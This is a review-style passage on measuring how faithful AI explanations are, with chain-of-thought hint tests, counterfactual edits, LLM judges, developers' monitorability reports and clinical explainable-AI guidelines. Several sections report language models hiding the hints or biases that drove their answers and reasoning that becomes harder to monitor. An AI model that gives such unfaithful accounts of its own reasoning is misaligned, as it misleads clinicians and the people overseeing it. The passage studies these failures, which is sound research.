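Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's original answer falls when the highlighted words are removed from the text. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept. For example, a model given the sentence "The patient is a retired teacher who wakes up breathless and has swollen ankles" gives heart failure a probability of 0.90, and the explanation highlights "wakes up breathless". If the probability is 0.60 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If it is 0.80 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

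Highlighting the whole sentence would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results for fixed amounts of text: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Removing words also creates unfamiliar inputs, as removing pixels does.

The results show that a more faithful explanation can be less plausible. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that determine how much it draws on each word. LIME had higher comprehensiveness in all seven collections, but attention weights agreed better with the human markings in five of them.

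Neither kind of measure is easy to apply to written reasons. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that there is no correct explanation to compare a written reason with. A reason may also use words that are not in the input, so there may be nothing to delete. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) worked around this by asking for explanations they could test, such as a copy of the text with the important words blanked out. They then gave the edited text back to the model to see whether its answer changed as the explanation implied. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and they concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

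### Changing a fact and reading the reason

Researchers can test an ordinary written explanation by changing one fact in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact. Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this approach well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biases to prompts, for example by putting the correct answer in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

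In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Turpin and colleagues looked for biases they had chosen in advance. Matton and colleagues wanted a test that covers every fact in a question, and they proceed as follows:

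1. A second language model lists the facts in the question and writes versions in which one fact is missing or different.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times and gives its reasons.
3. The effect of a fact is how far the distribution of answers moves when that fact changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
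4. The rate of mention is the share of the reasons that present the fact as an influence on the answer.
5. Faithfulness is the correlation between effect and rate of mention across the facts, from −1 to 1.

Suppose that the four heart-failure features affect the language model as much as they affect the formula, and that the effect is measured as the fall in risk. Reasons that always mention the first three features and never the hospital code score −0.33. Reasons that always mention the ejection fraction and the hospital code, and mention the other two half the time, score 0.96. Reasons that always mention all four get no score, because a correlation can't be calculated when every feature is mentioned equally often.

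Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are so wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) that the ranking could easily be wrong.

One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food and fluids. Deleting her mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented") changed Claude's answers more than deleting any other fact, with an effect of 0.32. Claude never mentioned her mental state in its reasons, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

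A single score may not show which facts a model's reasons leave out. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 again had the highest score, although its reasons concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's. The method also depends on the second language model, which sometimes made mistakes. It can fail when facts are correlated. For example, deleting a patient's age may not change the model's answer if the note still mentions a pension.

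### Planted hints

A test that takes less work is to add to a question one fact that should not affect the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends their work. Chen, Benton and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, including an expert's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, and an answer key hidden in the question's data. When a hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought disclosed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it.

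Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked 498 questions with and without each type of hint, and counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the wrong option the hint suggested. The chain of thought disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers he judged. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the number of parameters a model used.

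DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his definition of disclosure was broader, and that the model may have been updated between the two tests. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Clinicians usually read the final answer, not the chain of thought. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. Some of this gap may arise because final answers are shorter, but a person who reads only that answer still doesn't learn about the hint.

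These tests catch only one kind of omission, so an explanation that discloses the hint may still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning. Researchers can also find problems without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

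### Language models as raters

Researchers often use another language model to judge chains of thought, because nobody can read 10,000 of them by hand. The judge receives the text and a narrow question or a scale. Young gave the judges the hint and the chain of thought, with a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend rating the readability of reasoning text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a judge that researchers have calibrated against human ratings.

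Young judged the same answers in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The second searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as disclosure, and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models.

| Type of hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
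| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree most about the professor's opinion, with a kappa of only 0.06 for one pair that Young compared. A chain of thought might mention the professor, present an independent argument and arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a judge assessing whether the argument depends on the professor may not. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by phrase search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Young did not check either method against human labels, so his study cannot show which is more accurate.

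Agreement between language models and people is better documented for other tasks than for judging explanations. In a 2023 study of chatbot answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, often the first, and may favour their own. Researchers can reduce the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders. The preference for length is harder to remove, which matters here because a long explanation can look thorough.

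A language model judge that agrees closely with people about which answer is better may still be unable to apply medical criteria. Experts in the T-FIX study objected to how a language model applied the criteria for sepsis. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against asking people to judge faithfulness also applies to software. A judge that reads only the heart-failure reason cannot detect that the answer depended on the hospital code.

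### Predicting answers from the reason

Researchers can use counterfactual simulation to test whether a written explanation helps readers predict a model's answers to related questions, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim "because all aquatic animals swim". A reader would infer that the model will also say that starfish swim. If the model doesn't say so, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

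*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes between the precision and generality of an explanation. An explanation is precise if the predictions it supports match the model's actual answers, and general if it supports predictions about many different inputs. For example, "Dolphins swim because dolphins swim" is precise but not general, because it is of little use for predicting the model's answers about other animals.

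Like Hase and Bansal, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the gain over predictions made without the reason, but they also allow for how much room there is to improve:

normalised gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a reason raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 missing points, a normalised gain of 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the reasons lower accuracy.

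The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Both cases came from real data, which avoids the implausible cases that artificial edits can create. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing the reason it gave for its answer to the first.

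Reasons helped the predictors for every model, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was highest on diabetes data (42.8%) and lowest on moral dilemmas (6.0%). But about 6% to 15% of the reasons, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the breast cancer data, these failures were 1.83 times as common when the cases differed in radiation therapy as when they did not.

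*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, objects to existing faithfulness tests because a language model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness for two models. A perfect predictor would have reached normalised gains of 77.8% and 91.0%, while the models' reasons achieved 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only a minor part of the shortfall from 100%.

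Another experiment by Mayne and colleagues is less favourable to self-explanations than their paper's title suggests. They replaced each reason with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent across all five families, and they take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's reasons provided around nine tenths of the benefit without any information about how the first model had worked. Reasons may help largely because they give a sensible account of the task and good models tend to answer sensibly, but such an account would fail for the hospital code.

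The method works best when there are few possible answers. A reason such as "the summary should include the key event" may let someone predict the content of a news summary but not its wording, so researchers cannot simply count correct predictions. The same difficulty would arise with discharge letters.

### What developers report

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted by Mayne and colleagues). Developers have published more since then, mainly because they read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour by their models. They use the term monitorability for how well the text serves this purpose. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but differs from it, because a reader may be able to spot misbehaviour in a text that describes the computation only loosely.

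Davies and Bearman compared the reports of three leading developers. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, and still finds it consistently in internal tests, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models', and less faithful in some scenarios. It added that its concerns about monitoring rest largely on adversarial tests. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative but harder to monitor than its predecessors', and does not systematically report faithfulness.

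These reports can't be compared with one another, because each developer uses its own definitions and mostly private tests. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from three kinds of test, since none detects every fault:

- Planted hints show whether the text leaves out something that influenced the answer.
- Deleting or altering parts of the chain of thought shows whether the answer depends on it.
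- Rewording the text while keeping its meaning shows whether the answer depends on the exact wording, in a way that an ordinary reader would miss.

No developer yet reports all three. A hospital would also need results on medical questions, because faithfulness varies so much between tasks.

### Clinicians' ratings and measured faithfulness

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, measured the faithfulness of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical questions from MedQA. They also asked physicians to rate the same models' writing.

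In one test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, but exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so an answer can stay the same even when a clue the model used is removed. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, so the removals did more harm than good. The researchers conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but they compare a harm rate based on the 86 to 92 questions that a model had answered correctly with a help rate based on the 8 to 14 it had got wrong.

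The hint test gives clearer results. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of the other two models almost never did. Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become useless as models stop following hints, but these models, all from 2025, still followed very blunt ones.

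Five physicians then rated the models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. They rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, although it rarely disclosed a hint. Ten lay people rated all three models about equally well. ChatGPT's results suggest that a model can be rated well even if it rarely discloses hints, but the study compared only three models. The physicians also did not rate the answers on which Afolabi and colleagues had measured faithfulness, so the study can't show whether physicians give lower ratings to unfaithful reasons.

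*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models for clinical decisions, found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for incorrect ones, so a correct answer is not a reliable sign of a faithful explanation either. Redundant clues may partly explain this too.

A better study would have clinicians rate reasons whose faithfulness researchers had already measured. Claude's reasons in the case of the woman who collapsed at practice would be a good test. They leave out the fact that affected the answer most, but a clinician would have little cause to mark them down for this because the facts they do cite, her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, are medically relevant.

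## Guidelines that combine several criteria

A hospital choosing between explanations X and Y could ask clinicians, search the literature or run a removal test. Clinicians would prefer X and the literature would support it, but Y would score better on most removal tests. A guideline lets the hospital decide in advance which tests matter, who runs them and what the developers must report.

Few researchers combine tests of their own accord. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 papers that used explanation methods on medical images. Of these, 35% used computed measures alone, 8% asked physicians and only 5% did both. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 62 studies, counted 16 that measured fidelity, ten that measured stability and nine in which clinicians rated their trust or agreement.

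Salih and colleagues describe two guidelines in their cardiac review, but they needed no category for guideline use when they sorted their 213 studies. Both guidelines had appeared in journals shortly before the review's literature search, so cardiac researchers had had little time to adopt them.

### The Clinical XAI Guidelines

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents the Clinical XAI (explainable AI) Guidelines for developers who need an explanation method for medical images. The guidelines have five criteria. The review by Salih and colleagues mentions seven steps but names the same five criteria.

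| Criterion | Requirement | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can understand the explanation without technical knowledge of AI | Show clinicians sketches of possible explanations |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation fits the way physicians reason about such cases | Discuss sketches or prototypes with clinicians |
| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects how the model reached its output | Run removal tests, or use artificial data for which the model's reasons are known |
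| Informative plausibility | The plausibility of the explanation indicates whether the output is right | Test whether plausibility is related to correctness |
| Computational efficiency | The explanation arrives before clinicians need it | Time the method, and ask clinicians how long they can wait |

Truthfulness is another name for faithfulness. Understandability and clinical relevance apply to a form of explanation, such as heatmaps in general, so developers need to check them only once, early in a project. The other three criteria apply to each method that produces explanations in that form.

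The guidelines draw on earlier research and on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons completed an online survey. The survey contained a mock-up of an AI system for grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The system classified each tumour as lower-grade or high-grade from MRI scans and showed a heatmap, which the neurosurgeons rated. Most of the clinical support for the guidelines comes from the few physicians who gave interviews (five) or wrote comments (seven).

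The neurosurgeons easily understood that a heatmap marks the regions that influenced the model's output, so heatmaps met the first criterion. Other forms of explanation may not meet it. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that many health professionals found explanations hard to interpret, particularly SHAP values and charts.

Heatmaps only partly met the second criterion. A physician who reads a scan finds the important features, identifies what is abnormal about them and reasons towards a diagnosis. A heatmap shows where the features are but not what is wrong with them. One neurosurgeon could see which spots the heatmap highlighted but not why they were important. The physicians would have preferred explanations in a radiologist's language, a simple scoring model or a set of rules.

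Jin and colleagues require an explanation method to pass a test of truthfulness before anyone tests its informative plausibility. Otherwise, clinicians might reject a correct output because the method misdescribed the model. Developers who select methods for plausibility alone might also choose one that makes wrong outputs look convincing, so plausibility by itself is not one of the five criteria.

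### Informative plausibility

Clinicians tend to accept an output when its explanation looks sensible and to doubt it when the explanation looks odd. This protects patients only if explanations look odd when the model is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 study, warns of the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads clinicians to trust incorrect advice.

An explanation method has informative plausibility if its explanations look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. To test this, developers score the plausibility of many explanations and check whether the scores are higher for correct outputs. A high average score does not count in the method's favour.

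Suppose the hospital in the heart-failure example has started admitting healthier patients, so the model now overestimates the risk for anyone with that hospital's code. The methods behind X and Y give each feature the same attribution as before in any patient who has that feature. Plausibility here is the share of the attributions that goes to recognised risk factors.

| Patient's features | Model's output | Plausibility of X | Plausibility of Y |
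|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, age over 75 | 0.55 (about right) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Low ejection fraction, raised creatinine | 0.55 (about right) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age over 75, hospital code | 0.45 (too high) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Raised creatinine, hospital code | 0.45 (too high) | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Y's score drops for exactly the patients whose risk the model overestimates, so it can warn a clinician. X's score never changes and so gives no warning, yet X would rank higher in an ordinary comparison of plausibility because its average is 1.00 against Y's 0.63.

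The criterion works well here because the errors come from a feature that looks out of place, but many errors do not. A network can respond to the right tumour but misjudge its grade, and a faithful heatmap of that mistake will look sensible. A correct output can also have an implausible explanation if the model uses a real sign that doctors don't yet know, as may have happened with long QT syndrome. A faithful method can therefore fail the criterion, depending on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

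The test also requires enough wrong outputs to analyse, which is a problem for accurate models with small test sets. The statistical test doesn't involve clinicians, so it shows only whether an explanation contains a warning. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps contained a warning, but many clinicians still followed the biased models.

### Scoring heatmaps across several scans

Radiologists often combine several kinds of image, called modalities, of the same organ. For gliomas, they use four types of MRI scan: T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from fluid. In the smaller study by Jin, Li and Hamarneh, one of the six neurosurgeons spent 90% of the reading time on the contrast scan. The researchers concluded that a plausible heatmap has to emphasise the important scans and mark the right place on each.

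They combined these requirements in a measure called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

MSFI = Σ (φₘ × sₘ) / Σ φₘ, summed over the scans m

- φₘ is the importance of scan m to the model. The researchers blank out the scans in every combination and use the Shapley value to divide the model's accuracy among them.
- sₘ is the share of the heatmap on scan m that falls inside the area an expert outlined.

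Suppose the contrast scan has an importance of 0.8, FLAIR has 0.2 and the other two scans have 0. If 75% of the heatmap on the contrast scan and 25% of the heatmap on FLAIR fall inside the tumour, MSFI is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The highest possible score is 1.

MSFI measures the emphasis between scans less well than its definition suggests. Each share uses only the heatmap on its own scan, so the score would still be 0.65 if the heatmap on the contrast scan became ten times fainter, even though a viewer would then think that FLAIR mattered most. Jin and colleagues check the emphasis between scans separately, using the rank correlation between the importance of the scans and the total amount of heatmap on each.

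An advantage of MSFI is that it works with a rough box instead of an exact outline, because it penalises only highlighting outside the marked area. It does not penalise a heatmap for missing most of a tumour, so one with a single bright dot inside the tumour would still get a perfect share.

The neurosurgeons' average ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with MSFI and 0.57 with a simpler measure that ignores the importance of each scan, so accounting for importance barely brought the score closer to their judgement. The neurosurgeons also disagreed widely among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.009, almost exactly the level expected by chance. Jin and colleagues see this inconsistency as a reason to automate the scoring. A computed score is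 repeatable, but when raters disagree this much, it is hard to say whose judgement it reproduces.

### Results for 16 heatmap methods

Jin and colleagues applied their guidelines to 16 heatmap methods and two tasks. One task was grading gliomas, on which their five networks were right 89% of the time on average. The other was finding tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, from three MRI views. For this task, they tested 12 of the methods on five networks with an average area under the curve of 0.79.

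They used three tests of truthfulness. In the removal test, they deleted the most important parts of the images first and compared the loss of performance with the loss from deleting parts in random order. A score of 0 means the heatmap did no better than random order. The second test was the rank correlation described above.

For the third test, they made artificial brain scans in which only the tumour's shape indicated its grade. The shape on the contrast scan always matched the correct grade, and the shape on FLAIR matched it 70% of the time. The trained network was right 99% of the time when only the contrast scan showed the correct shape and never when only FLAIR did, so it relied on the contrast scan. Because they knew this, they could treat MSFI on these scans as a measure of truthfulness.

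The table gives results for six of the methods. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from random combinations of parts of the image.

| Method | Removal test, brain | Removal test, knee | MSFI, artificial scans | Median MSFI when right, brain | Median MSFI when wrong, brain | Seconds per heatmap, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
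| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 449 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 2,205 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 14.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | not tested | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 1,713 |

On the knee scans, none of the methods beat the random order, a clear failure of truthfulness. The brain results are harder to interpret because the tests gave conflicting results. LIME and SmoothGrad did well on the removal test and very badly on the artificial scans. The removal test uses only the order of importance, while MSFI depends on where the whole heatmap falls, so a diffuse heatmap can rank the tumour first and still get a low MSFI. Across all 16 methods, the ranking on artificial scans was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the ranking on the removal test for real brain scans. The removal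 ranking for the brain did not significantly predict the one for the knee either.

The removal scores for the two tasks are also on different scales. For one brain network, accuracy averaged 87% under random removal but 18% when removal followed the order given by Shapley value sampling. Guessing between two grades would give about 50%, so the network probably predicted the less common grade for nearly every damaged scan. For the knee, the researchers measured the area under the curve, which seldom falls far below 0.5, so there was much less room for a large difference between random and ordered removal. A brain score of 0.5 is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the knee scores.

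Guided backpropagation was the only method that did well on all three tests for the brain. But it had failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. It also tends to follow edges, which might explain part of its success on the artificial scans, since the outline of a tumour is an edge.

None of the methods had enough informative plausibility to be useful. On the brain scans, six of the 16 had significantly higher MSFI when the network was right. Occlusion had the clearest difference, but its scores for right and wrong outputs overlapped so much that a clinician could not judge an output from one heatmap. Some of the difference also came from tumour grade, since heatmaps of high-grade tumours generally scored higher. When the researchers analysed the grades separately, only occlusion and a closely related method still showed a difference, and only for tumours that the network classified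 as high-grade. On the knee scans, no method showed a difference.

MSFI on the brain scans did rise with the network's confidence (correlations between 0.18 and 0.60). But as Jin and colleagues point out, a clinician can read that confidence from the network's output without a heatmap.

They suggest that methods applied after training may capture only part of what happens inside a network. This is a reasonable explanation for the knee, where the heatmaps failed even the removal test. For the brain, another possibility is that the network usually responded to the tumour but sometimes misjudged it. That would explain why guided backpropagation's heatmaps looked almost equally plausible whether the network was right or wrong. In that case, a more faithful heatmap would not solve the problem, because clinicians would still need to know what the network had found in the tumour, which is the information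 the neurosurgeons had lacked.

The knee test could also give a high score to a network that looked at the wrong part of the meniscus, because one of the researchers, who has a medical degree, drew boxes around the whole meniscus rather than the tear.

Speed was a problem for only some methods. Several took a few seconds, but Shapley value sampling took about 37 minutes per brain heatmap. That may be acceptable for planning next week's operation but not for an emergency.

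Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods is suitable for clinical use. They set no numerical threshold for truthfulness in their guidelines and note that the required level may depend on the task. Their conclusion is convincing for the knee task, but whether it holds for the brain task depends on how much error a hospital is willing to accept.

### INTRPRT

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, focus more on designing explanations than on scoring them. They argue that transparency is a relationship between a model and a user rather than a property of the model. An explanation that is clear to a radiologist may mean nothing to a patient, so developers have to study their users before building anything.

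A review of 68 medical imaging studies found that none reported research into users' needs before building the model. Only 30 named the intended users, who were always clinicians, and only three tested the finished system with users.

The name of their guideline, INTRPRT, comes from six themes: incorporation (how developers work with users), interpretability (the technical method), target (who the users are), reporting (how developers evaluate the system), prior (what is already known about the users) and task. Developers follow six steps:

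1. Specify the clinical situation, its requirements and the users.
2. Justify the chosen kind of explanation and grade the evidence for it.
3. Show that the model follows this justification.
4. Decide how to present the explanation.
5. Report how well the model performs its task.
6. Test whether the explanation is correct and whether it has the intended effect on users.

The grades in step 2 run from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the developers did not investigate their users. Level 1 means they asked users once, for example in a survey, but did not check their conclusions with those users. Level 2 means they used public evidence, such as clinical guidelines, Delphi reports or published studies of similar systems. Level 3 means users gave feedback repeatedly during development.

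Chen and colleagues rank a published guideline above a single survey of the people who will use the system because developers may ask irrelevant questions in the survey, with nobody to correct them. They also accept that clinicians are hard to recruit, and Level 2 lets developers justify a design without them. However, a guideline on reading mammograms describes how radiologists work in general, so developers who rely on it may not learn that the radiologists at one hospital find a particular display confusing.

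For the heart-failure model, X and Y would both have Level 2 support, because doctors already use risk scores that list risk factors and their weights. Only step 6 could distinguish them, and it might not. Chen and colleagues define correctness as agreement between the information in the explanation and the justification for the design. If the justification is that clinicians reason from known risk factors, X fits it better than Y. A developer who uses INTRPRT should therefore add an explicit test of faithfulness.

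### CLIX-M

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, cover clinical decision support in general, including models that use tables of patient data. Their checklist has 14 items in four groups:

- Purpose: what the explanations are for.
- Clinical attributes: domain relevance, coherence and actionability.
- Decision attributes: correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness and causal validity.
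- Model attributes: links to the course of the patient's illness, bias and fairness, troubleshooting, interpretation of the findings, and limitations.

For each item, the checklist indicates whether it applies during development, clinical evaluation or both, and where in a paper to report it.

Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales. They rate domain relevance from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant", and coherence, which is close to plausibility, from "very incoherent" to "very coherent". For actionability, they choose from "not actionable", "slightly actionable", "actionable" and "highly actionable". The relevance and coherence scales have no neutral option, so raters have to give a positive or negative answer. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts and reporting how many chose each answer.

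They illustrate actionability with the length of a patient's stay in hospital. A long stay indicates a higher risk of deterioration, but a clinician can't do anything about it. They advise developers to display only highly relevant, actionable features to clinicians, and to show other features only as optional background, if at all. This keeps a screen readable in an intensive care unit, but it could be dangerous if applied to the heart-failure model. The hospital code is neither medically relevant nor actionable, so a developer who followed the advice would remove it from explanation Y, and clinicians would see something much like X.

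The item on bias and fairness offers some protection because it requires developers to look for features with suspiciously high importance. They would find the hospital code with Y but nothing with X.

Brankovic and colleagues include an item on correctness, which they define as the share of explanations that match a ground truth. For images, they suggest measuring it with intersection over union and hit rate. When the ground truth is an area that an expert marked, these measures test plausibility rather than faithfulness. None of the 14 items explicitly requires a removal test or any other direct test of faithfulness.

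Brankovic and colleagues criticise the Clinical XAI Guidelines for being specific to imaging and for covering only clinical attributes. The first criticism is fair, but the guidelines also cover truthfulness and computational efficiency, and they are stricter on truthfulness than Brankovic and colleagues' newer guidelines.

### Comparing the three

| | Clinical XAI Guidelines | INTRPRT | CLIX-M |
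|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Five, from understandability to computational efficiency | Six themes and six design steps | 14 items in four groups |
| Who assesses | Clinicians judge the form of explanation, and developers test the methods | Developers, ideally with repeated feedback from users | Clinicians rate three items, and developers handle most of the others |
| Output | A verdict on each criterion | A level of evidence from 0 to 3, and a report on design and testing | Ratings, measurements and written answers |
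| Pass mark | No number, but truthfulness comes before informative plausibility | None | None, because the threshold depends on the purpose |

Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the ratings, since each clinical attribute is a distinct concept and a total gives at most a general impression of usability. Suppose clinicians give explanation X scores of 4, 4 and 3 for relevance, coherence and actionability, and give explanation Y scores of 3, 2 and 3. The totals are 11 and 8. If a developer then adds a score for truthfulness on the same scale, with 1 for X and 4 for Y, both totals become 12, and the false explanation looks as good as the true one.

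Jin and colleagues avoid this by making truthfulness a condition, so X fails before anyone considers its plausibility. But they don't provide the threshold that such a condition needs. Guidelines also disagree on the order of the tests. *Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, puts plausibility before fidelity in its framework, which the next section describes.

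The choice of criteria is equally unsettled. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* assessed explanations by understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference. Those criteria suit a review of clinicians' views, but they leave out faithfulness.

### Who was consulted, and whether guidelines help

These guidelines draw on a rather narrow range of people. Jin and colleagues relied on neurosurgeons who looked at one kind of tumour, and asked two physicians and several researchers to comment on the guidelines. Chen and colleagues took their themes from published studies. Brankovic and colleagues used the literature and a qualitative study by the Australian e-Health Research Centre, where several of them work.

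Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, probably describe the same study, since all seven of them also worked on CLIX-M. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw alerts from a model that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, but the other method did not include it among its three factors. The clinicians were not very concerned about such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate.

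This attitude is sensible for someone with a deteriorating patient, but it shows why clinicians' priorities alone cannot determine the criteria. At least one of the two explanations may have misdescribed the model, and the clinicians had little reason to care. Rahman and colleagues had also chosen only cases in which the alert was correct, so nobody had to use an explanation to catch a mistake. CLIX-M includes an item on consistency between methods, though these clinicians would probably not have asked for one.

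No published trial appears to have tested whether developers who use any of these guidelines produce better explanations. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and planned a Delphi study with a wider group of experts, followed eventually by trials at several institutions. No results from the Delphi study seem to have appeared by October 2026. The EQUATOR Network lists CLIX-M in its library of reporting guidelines (*Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, 2025), which makes the checklist easier to find but does not validate it.

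The experiment by Jin and colleagues is the best evidence available that their criteria can expose weak methods. It cannot show that the criteria lead developers to good methods, because no method passed. To test this directly, researchers would give several teams the same model with a hidden flaw, such as the hospital code, and randomly assign half of the teams a guideline. Clinicians would then use each team's explanations, and the researchers would count how many noticed the flaw. Researchers could also ask two teams to apply the same guideline to the same system, since a guideline is of limited use if the teams reach different verdicts.

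Salih and colleagues doubt that one general guideline can suit every medical application, and the evidence supports them. The heatmap methods that worked best on brain scans did no better than chance on knee images. Actionability is central in intensive care, where clinicians can respond to a falling oxygen level, but a pathologist grading a tumour needs to know whether the grade is right, and the explanation doesn't have to identify anything that can be changed. Jin and colleagues assume in their description of clinical relevance that the physician is reading an image.

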